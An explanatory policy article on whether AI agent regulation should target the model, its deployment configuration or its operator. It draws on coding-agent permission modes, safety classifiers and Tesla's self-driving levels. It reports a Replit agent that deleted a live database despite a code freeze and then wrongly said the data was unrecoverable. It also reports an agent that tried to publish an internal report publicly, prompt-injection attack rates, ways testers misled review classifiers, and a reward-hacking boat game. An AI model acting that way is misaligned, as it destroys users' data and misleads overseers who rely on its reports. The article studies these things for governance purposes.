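# Model, configuration or operator: what to regulate when one AI system can run with or without supervision

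## The question and three answers: model, configuration, operator

An AI agent is software that uses a trained model to carry out a task over many steps, acting through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Many agents can run either with a person approving each action or with nobody watching, and switching between the two can take a single change in a settings menu. Lawmakers who want to regulate agents therefore have to decide whether a rule should apply to the model, the way someone has set it up, or the person or firm that runs it.

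A firm might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent matches incoming invoices to purchase orders and prepares the bank transfers. In one setting, a clerk approves every transfer. In the other, the agent pays invoices of up to 10,000 dollars by itself and sends only larger ones to the clerk. The model is the same in both settings, but in the second, a 9,000-dollar payment to a nonexistent supplier would go out without anyone looking at it.

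Payments are also hard to take back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents by what they can do. Its top class includes payments, final submissions and changes to authoritative records because these are hard to undo. Drafts are a class lower because a person can easily amend or delete them. On this account, an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorised it. The clerk's approval gives the firm a chance to stop a bad transfer, but it doesn't make the transfer easier to undo.

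### Who controls what

The model is the trained network, meaning its weights (the numbers set by training) and its capabilities, before anyone decides how to run it. The deployment configuration is everything around the model in use: tools, permissions, approval steps, limits and safeguards. For the invoice agent, this includes the bank connection, the approved supplier list and the 10,000-dollar limit. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can change how people supervise it, in this example the firm.

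The line between a model and the rest of a system is less settled than these definitions suggest. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

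Where a court draws that line can decide whom it punishes. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind the model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy did not change the model, where the data may already have been embedded.

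In an ordinary supply chain four parties share control of the invoice agent, and each has a blind spot.

| Party | What it decides | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to train the model and what the model refuses to do | Which tools and limits customers add, and whether a person reviews the payments later |
| Product maker | Which tools and settings exist, and which are on by default | Weaknesses in the model that the developer has not disclosed |
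| Employer (the operator) | The bank connection, the payment limit and who approves | Why the model makes the mistakes it makes |
| User (the clerk) | Whether to approve a draft and, if the employer allows it, whether to switch approval off | Much of what the agent did before the draft appeared |

One company can fill several of these places. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count seven stages between the chip maker and the end user, and note that Google occupies four.

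Developers can see less of how their models are used than an outsider might expect. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, Anthropic had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session and could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make the general point that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has put the model into a particular agent with particular tools. They add that the EU AI Act's duties for providers and deployers largely leave out the outside firms that supply those tools.

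### Autonomy as a setting

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as separate from a model's capability. In this view, designers decide how far an agent can work without its user. To show that autonomy can vary on its own, the paper describes five ways of running an agent with the same model, tools, computer environment and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). Each is named after the role left to the user.

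An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help with tasks such as search queries or code completion. A collaborator splits the plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over any of its tasks. A consultant cannot take over directly, but gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

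The clerk in the invoice firm is an approver in the first setting. In the second, the clerk becomes an observer for invoices up to 10,000 dollars and stays an approver above that. (Feng and colleagues' "operator" is a role for the user at the lowest level of autonomy. The operator as a target of law is the firm, and the firm remains the operator at all five levels.)

Anthropic's data are consistent with this. In Claude Code, its coding agent, newer users let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth across model releases. If capability alone had driven the increase, it should have jumped with each new model. These figures come from one company's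 product for programmers, so the rates are weak evidence about accounts departments.

Autonomy and capability can vary separately, but not every combination is sensible. Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent does on its own, the fewer of its errors people catch, so a firm that wants reliable results has to restrict what the agent can do. The 10,000-dollar limit is one such restriction.

"Supervision" also covers more than one activity. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's activity. They use "oversight" for what people do afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, to detect and repair failures and discourage future ones. The clerk's approval is control, and so is the payment limit, which software enforces with nobody present. An auditor who reviews last month's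 payments exercises oversight. The firm's unsupervised mode can therefore keep a lot of supervision in this wide sense, although nobody is there to stop a particular payment.

Restoring a human approver may not help much. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human who approves what the software has in effect already decided may provide only the appearance of oversight, and Feng and colleagues worry that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp decisions. Auditors are limited too, because they must understand enough to recognise a bad payment and can prevent the next one only if there is a control that will stop it.

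### Trigger, duty-holder and checkpoint

Deciding what the law should target involves three choices: the trigger, the duty-holder and the checkpoint. The trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply, such as a compute threshold, a mode of use or a type of firm. The duty-holder is the person or firm that must comply and faces the penalty. The checkpoint is what a regulator can inspect to see whether the duty-holder complied, such as a log, a licence or a gateway.

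Lawmakers can decide separately what triggers a rule, who bears the duty, and where compliance is checked. A legislature worried about invoice agents might write a rule that applies whenever software makes a payment without approval (a fact about the configuration), put the duty on the employer (the operator), and have inspectors check the bank's payment records, which the employer cannot easily alter. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was triggered by a fact about the model (training with more than 10²⁶ operations), put the duty on the company, and checked compliance through a report to the government. Two people who both want to "regulate the operator" may disagree if one means that only certain firms should fall under a rule and the other means that any firm should pay when its system does harm.

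To decide who should hold the duty, Curl and Rozenshtein start from the tort-law principle of the "least-cost avoider", under which the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should bear the liability. They concede that people will disagree about who that is, and the invoice agent shows why. The developer could train the model to be more suspicious of odd invoices, the product maker could ship the agent with approval switched on, the employer could lower the limit, and the clerk could read more carefully.

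On enforcement, they say policymakers should ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences of a breach are enough to deter it. They also cite a finding from criminology that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A heavy fine may therefore achieve little if the checkpoint is weak.

### Four tests

Four tests help compare possible targets, and the first is whether a regulator can see the target at all. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast a chip shipment crossing a border, which officials can verify fairly easily, with a company's internal safety practices, which they mostly can't. A permission setting inside an employer's own account is also hard to verify, though it may be possible to make it easier. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the site of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a way to score an agent's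 autonomy from the code that runs it, without running the agent. Hadfield (2026) discusses registers for frontier models and for autonomous agents in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Code inspection requires someone to hand over the code, and Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't capture how user and agent interact.

A configuration is less likely than a model's weights to stay fixed after approval. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A change in the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate, and adding one tool that can manipulate a database might be enough. The weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version or someone trains the model further.

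Someone also has to be answerable for what is regulated. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" with agents, in which so many parties share responsibility, control and knowledge that none has a complete view of the risk. A usable regulatory target leads to a party that a court can reach, that can change what is regulated, and that can afford to pay.

The last test is whether the regulatory target tracks the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues fault the EU AI Act because its most demanding duties depend largely on a system's intended use and the compute behind a model, while an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions. An operator can therefore give an agent more power without taking on heavier duties. The mode of supervision is also an imperfect guide to risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns money unaided, which looks more dangerous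 than one that needs a click of approval, but the two carry similar risks if the user will simply click.

### Why a trigger can pass one test and fail another

Legislators usually regulate a proxy for the thing they care about, choosing one that people can recognise and check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. "Misspecification" comes from technical AI safety. For example, in 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a program in a boat-racing game for points, assuming that it would collect them by finishing the race. Instead, it drove in circles, picking up bonuses and crashing into other boats.

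The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule "no vehicles in the park" shows the same gap in law. If the rule is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If it is meant to keep the park quiet, it is under-inclusive, because it allows loudspeakers. A proxy can still be useful. Some drivers are safe at 60 and others are dangerous at 50, but "Speed Limit 55" is a better rule than "drive safely" because drivers and police can both apply it.

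Sometimes a legal definition fits its target too poorly to keep. In 2011 Nevada passed a law on cars that drive themselves "without the active intervention of a human operator", but its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

American export controls on supercomputers failed more slowly. They applied to computers above a threshold speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The government raised the threshold from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 by the end of 2000. Officials could still measure a computer's speed, but it had stopped tracking the risk by the late 1990s, when buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Controls based on that measure stayed in force until 2006.

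Compute thresholds for AI models have the same weakness. The cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, and as methods improve, models below it gain abilities that only models above it used to have.

People also deliberately adapt to a proxy. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recorders, but its definition excluded recordings on computer hard drives. An appeals court held that the Act didn't cover an early mp3 player, and acknowledged that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer. A rule triggered by unapproved payments of 10,000 dollars or more would give the invoice firm a reason to set its limit at 9,999.

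The article recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule often and update it quickly. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, give a reason to expect less from updating alone. AI developers now organise whole development pipelines around tests and audits, so a regulator who keeps replacing measures that no longer work is treating a system-wide problem as a fault in each measure.

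### The usual case for each target

The argument for regulating the model is that a small number of developers train the models on which many products run, so rules for those developers can reach many products. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a security flaw in a model can pass down to everything built on it. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise rules built around technical artefacts, but they accept that some risks are best dealt with at the model level. Limiting a model's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data works more reliably than requiring every downstream firm to add overlapping safeguards. Rules near the top of the supply chain also suit harms that don't depend on context, and they remain useful when the wrongdoer is anonymous or abroad.

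Supporters of regulating the configuration argue that the same model poses different dangers in the invoice agent's two settings. Anthropic writes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and emerges from the model, the user and the product together. A rule on configurations can restrict unattended payments and leave drafting alone. Its supporters do not have to favor human approval of every action. Anthropic, which sells agents, opposes requiring such approval because it says this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It wants policymakers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

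The case for regulating the operator is that it chose the setting. The firm decided that payments of up to 10,000 dollars could go out without anyone reading them. It also knows its suppliers and benefits from the clerk's saved time, and a court can find it. Entity-based regulation of frontier developers applies a related idea further up the supply chain by making duties depend on what kind of company trains the model. Regulating the operator also removes a temptation to switch off approval to avoid blame. Under California's AB 316, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain, a defendant cannot disclaim responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously.

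## Permission settings in coding agents

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a programmer's computer or on a server. One bad command can delete a folder, publish a password or take a website offline. Coding agents therefore have a permission setting that controls which actions they may take without asking. Most of the evidence on how people use such settings comes from these agents, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic counted among customers who build on its models.

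### How Claude Code decides whether an action runs

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, runs checks in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. It first checks rules written by the user or an employer. An allow rule lets an action through, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule makes the program stop and ask a person. A programmer might allow the command that runs the project's tests and deny any command that publishes code.

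The next category is low-risk actions. The agent can read the project's files without approval. In auto mode, it can also edit most of them without approval, because programmers can review and undo those edits through version control, which records each change to the code.

The permission mode determines how the program handles the remaining actions, which are mainly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project. In manual mode, the program shows the proposed action and waits for a person to approve it. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the action instead. In bypass mode, the action runs immediately.

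Suppose a programmer asks the agent to tidy up a shared project, and the agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. Manual mode would show the programmer the command. In auto mode, the classifier would block it by default, unless the programmer had asked for a force push to that particular branch. Bypass mode would let it run, though this mode keeps a few checks, such as asking before any command that would delete the user's entire home folder. Users can turn off that check too, by setting a variable whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions".

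Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the classifier's two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first flagged. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but increased the share of dangerous actions let through. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

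After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking a person. If nobody is available during an unattended run, the agent skips the action and continues its other work.

### How OpenAI's Codex compares

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent can reach. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask before going beyond those limits. In the standard setup described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands inside the project folder but has no network access. OpenAI's newer *Permissions* page lists three modes, which correspond roughly to Claude Code's.

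| Who reviews a risky action | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Manual: asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests | Ask for approval: asks before using the network or leaving the project folder |
| A model | Auto: the classifier reviews what the rules and the exemption for project files leave over | Auto-review: a second agent rules on requests that would otherwise go to the user |
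| Nobody | Bypass: runs almost everything at once | Full access: no sandbox and no approvals |
| Starting mode | Auto, since August 2026 | Ask for approval |

A person is asked to approve fewer commands under Codex's "Ask for approval" setting than under Claude Code's manual mode, because Codex runs commands inside the project folder without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. A person would have had to rule on the other 720, but Auto-review did so instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

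OpenAI used to offer a stricter policy called "untrusted", under which Codex ran only commands known to be safe on its own and asked before running any that might change something. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 August 2026, according to *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026). Anyone who still has it in a settings file now gets an error message. No single setting replaces it for people who want the agent to edit files but ask before each risky command, so they have to write rules for particular commands. A regulation that required the policy by name would have needed amending when OpenAI withdrew it.

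### Who can change the setting

A Claude Code user changes the permission mode by pressing Shift+Tab and can switch to auto mode without confirming, but has to enable bypass mode when starting the program. The first time, the user also has to accept responsibility in a warning dialog for actions taken without permission checks, though this dialog doesn't appear in unattended runs.

Anthropic lets administrators fix the starting mode for a whole company through managed settings and forbid auto mode or bypass mode. OpenAI gives Codex administrators similar powers. In its own configuration, OpenAI requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox, which rules out full access.

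Anthropic has also tried to stop outsiders and the agent from choosing the permission mode. Anyone who contributes to a shared project can add a settings file, but Claude Code ignores any line in it that turns on auto or bypass mode. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface, because the agent could use them to change its own permissions.

The vendor affects the most users because it sets the mode for everyone who has not picked one. Until August 2026, Claude Code started in manual mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) for the news site 9to5Mac. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through cloud companies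 kept manual mode at first, but by November Anthropic listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users who had chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

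The change of default complicates the argument that operators should answer for the setting because they chose it. A small firm that had never changed its settings had a person approving commands on 13 August, but not in new sessions the next day. The firm had a chance to object, because Anthropic displayed a notice and the firm's administrator could have locked in the old mode in advance. But if a law penalised firms for *choosing* unsupervised operation, this firm could fairly reply that it chose nothing. A law that made the operator responsible for whatever mode is running would avoid this problem.

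### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic infers that many people approve single commands by reflex but read plans. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve by reflex, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

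Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Almost half had written an allow rule for such commands, often one that permits any Python script, which is close to permitting anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One settings file there always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

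Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users let every action run without approving each one about twice as often as new users did. Manual mode was still the default at the time, so they had to switch out of it to do this. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The higher interruption rate fits that interpretation, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction whether or not anyone is watching closely.

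### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

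The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%, when Anthropic ran the same commands past it. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Since the classifier and the testers judged the same commands, the results also show the effect of requiring approval from both. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone.

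Human approval did poorly in this study, but the conditions put it at a disadvantage. The testers were paid to finish a coding exercise and had none of their own code or data, and no employer, at risk, so they had little reason to study each prompt. A programmer about to change a database that customers depend on might read more carefully. The study also used obviously dangerous commands, which should be the easiest for a classifier to catch. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, and it did not publish how often the classifier or the testers refused harmless commands in the same sessions.

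In an earlier test on harder cases, in March 2026, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code) as permission for a force push. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in real work, and a test on staged commands may understate what they add.

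Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had picked their own modes, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

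The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of mode. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, planted malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Against Anthropic's newest models, 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode and none in auto mode. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two thirds, but Claude without review still did better than Codex with it. For this risk, a rule based only on the permission setting would have treated Claude in bypass mode as more dangerous than Codex with Auto-review. The test covered only this kind of attack, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

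### Whether a machine check counts as supervision

In supervised mode, a person either approves actions or watches and can step in before harm is done. Auto mode does not guarantee either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode. He often has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to, which is loose supervision. He has also started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of changes for him to review in the morning. The permission setting was the same both times, so an inspector who knew only the setting could not tell whether anyone was watching.

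In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the classifier is a control because it can prevent a failure, while Zhou's morning review is oversight. A control can be very effective without a person. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the program asked the user what to do. Trębacz and colleagues nonetheless warn against relying on Auto-review to guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

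If a law counted every human click as supervision, manual mode would rank above auto mode, although Anthropic's tester study suggests the opposite order. The EU AI Act's human oversight duties have the same problem, as do rules that a recruiter can satisfy by signing off on a program's ranking of applicants. If the law instead accepted any machine check as supervision, a vendor could comply by using a classifier that nobody outside the company had tested. Millions of users may also depend on the same classifier, so a trick that fools it could work against all of them, whereas careless human reviewers make different mistakes from one another.

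Legislators could treat auto mode as unsupervised but count it as a safeguard, and require human approval only for certain actions. Some users already work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand because, he told Vorwerck, "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An employer can do the same in Claude Code with ask rules, which require a person to approve chosen commands even in auto mode. An inspector could check for such rules in a company's managed settings.

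### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from chat instructions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the instruction in capital letters. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

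No permission setting enforced the freeze, which existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit gave him no way to lock the code. The agent could reach the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate it from the development database. Lemkin had chosen the product and given the instructions, but Replit had decided what the agent could access and which controls customers had.

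Replit took responsibility for the deletion, at least commercially. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Both were changes to the deployment configuration that did not require a new model.

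Users of other agents can make Lemkin's mistake. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier applies instructions such as "don't push", but it finds them by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, the program may shorten the conversation and drop the instruction. Anthropic therefore tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. It applies to lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

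The bar applies to the whole supply chain. Suppose the law had been in force and an executive listed in Lemkin's database had lost money because of the deletion, then sued Replit, Lemkin's company and the developer of the underlying model in California. None of them could have defended itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 does not make any of them liable, however. The executive would still have to establish a legal claim, for example by proving that a defendant's carelessness caused the loss. Under the law, defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. Replit might have blamed Lemkin's decision to build on a live database, and Lemkin's company might have blamed the missing lock.

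The permission setting does not affect whether AB 316 applies, but it matters later as evidence of fault. When a Claude Code user accepts the warning about bypass mode, the program records this in a settings file, which a vendor could show to a court. A plaintiff could show that the vendor knew a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and argue that it should have foreseen the harm. The court would need to establish which mode was on at the time, but AB 316 does not require anyone to record it.

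### Whether a regulator could see the setting

Codex can already produce a suitable log. When telemetry is on, it records the sandbox and approval policy at the start of each conversation. For each tool decision, it records whether the action went ahead and whether the decision came from a user or the configuration. An inspector could use that log to find out whether anyone had approved a particular command. But OpenAI leaves telemetry off by default, and the company under inspection decides whether to turn it on and where to store the logs. A legislature could require such logs at fairly low cost, since the software exists, but it would still have to deal with firms that edit them.

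Vendors' data on their users' settings is another source of evidence. Anthropic must have used such data to report how many sessions start in bypass mode. It has also let three outside research groups use its privacy-preserving tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups had this access by agreement with the company, and a regulator would need a legal power to demand the same.

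Even the vendor cannot directly see whether a person is supervising when customers build their own agents on its models. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls from such customers. It had to ask Claude to judge this from the context of each call, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

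*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* uses code inspection, which works better for some agents than for others. If the program that connects a company's model to its tools sends every payment to a clerk, an inspector can see that in the code. But Claude Code has manual, auto and bypass modes in one program, and the command that starts it, the settings files or the vendor's default determines which one runs. An inspector could learn from the code which modes exist, but would need the settings or a log to learn which one was on at a given time.

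The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose face a similar problem. Claude Code reaches its highest autonomy level in bypass mode, so a certificate for the product would be the same whether the firm using it was cautious or reckless. A certifier could instead approve one company's locked configuration, with bypass mode disabled, but would then have to keep up with changes to the software. Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026, and by November its documentation described features that needed version 2.1.311. Some of the releases in between changed which mode a session starts in or what the classifier blocks.

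All of these checks depend on somebody other than the user controlling part of the system, but people who host an agent themselves can control all of it. OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, has a mode called "full" that executes commands on the host computer without approval prompts. Codex is open source, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* includes an option to run it with local models through LM Studio or Ollama. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained weights, the user can delete the approval step, rewrite the reviewer's instructions and falsify the log, and no vendor can change the default or switch a mode off from its servers.

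For a self-hosted agent, a regulator can act only on the operator and the outside services the agent needs. A code-hosting site can refuse changes to a protected branch until a second person approves them, whatever the settings on the agent's machine. A bank can likewise hold a payment until a second person approves it, and it keeps its own record of who did. Neither can stop an agent from deleting files on its owner's computer, but that loss falls mostly on the person who removed the controls.

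## Driving software used both as driver assistance and as self-driving

Whether a person is supervising driving software can determine whether a company needs a permit and who receives a traffic ticket, whereas a coding agent's permission setting does not affect whether AB 316 applies. Tesla, for example, sells software called Full Self-Driving for use under a driver's supervision, and it also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel on software with the same name.

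### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but someone in the driver's seat must take over when the car signals them to. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver under set conditions, which can include a mapped area and the weather, according to the Miami Herald.

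The levels of driving automation describe what the person must still do, so a system can drive very well and still be at Level 2. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that those owners remain responsible for the car at all times. The maker decides what to require of the driver, so it strongly influences its product's level and therefore which laws apply.

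### One product name, two legal classes

In private cars, the software is a Level 2 system that Tesla calls "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *Tesla Self-Certifies Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles in Texas* (Singh, 2026) reports that Tesla itself certified the software in its robotaxis as Level 4 on 28 May 2026, the day a new Texas law took effect. The certification covered a small fleet. *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) counted 42 Tesla vehicles on the state's register, compared with 577 for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. At that point Tesla had certified only the Model Y, which it also sells to the public.

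It is less clear how much software the two versions share. In June 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the first robotaxis were unmodified factory cars running a new version of the software, which Tesla would soon merge into the main one. The two products therefore share hardware and software origins, but their shared name doesn't mean they run identical code today.

Their deployment configurations certainly differ. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a service in six American metropolitan areas that mostly covers small parts of each city, favours low-speed routes and largely avoids highways. Tesla also manages the fleet. A system could reasonably count as Level 4 under those restrictions and as Level 2 on any road an owner chooses, even if the model were the same.

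Owners cannot switch to the unsupervised mode themselves. In October 2026 Tesla postponed the mode's release in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027 and said owners would begin by adding their cars to its robotaxi fleet. If that happens, a car could be a Level 2 vehicle on its owner's morning commute and a Level 4 taxi in the afternoon, with Tesla replacing the owner as operator.

Tesla's Cybercab can run only as a self-driving car, because it has no steering wheel or pedals for a supervising driver. It already carries passengers in some American cities, and AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reported in November that Tesla had begun selling it.

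### Texas: a commercial trip without a driver

In Texas, a company needs state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis S.B. 2807*, 2025). The requirement doesn't apply to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), because a person is driving. It also wouldn't apply to a private car that drove itself across town to collect its owner, because the trip isn't commercial. Any self-driving car must still meet some general requirements, including insurance.

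To get the authorisation, a company files written statements about itself and its vehicles. It must acknowledge that the vehicles meet the law's requirements, such as being able to stop safely if the driving system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles. If the paperwork is complete, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must approve the application, and the authorisation does not expire. The analysis mentions no road test by the state.

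Most of the state's control comes later. Police address traffic citations to the authorisation holder. Operating without authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day is a separate offence. If a vehicle is unsafe and has caused serious injury, or is likely to, the department can move to suspend the authorisation, but it must first give the company time to fix the problem. The company can then demand a hearing, and it automatically gets its authorisation back if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the department's final determination.

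The Texas trigger is easy to check, since anyone can see an empty driver's seat. In June 2026 the Texas DMV opened an online process for the public to report what they see, announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the company's statements about safety are true.

### California: what the car is capable of

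In California, whether a vehicle is regulated as autonomous depends on its capability. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a vehicle as autonomous if its driving system can work without a person controlling or monitoring it. The definition covers vehicles capable of operating at Levels 3 to 5 and those designed with that goal. A test vehicle with a safety driver is still subject to the rules.

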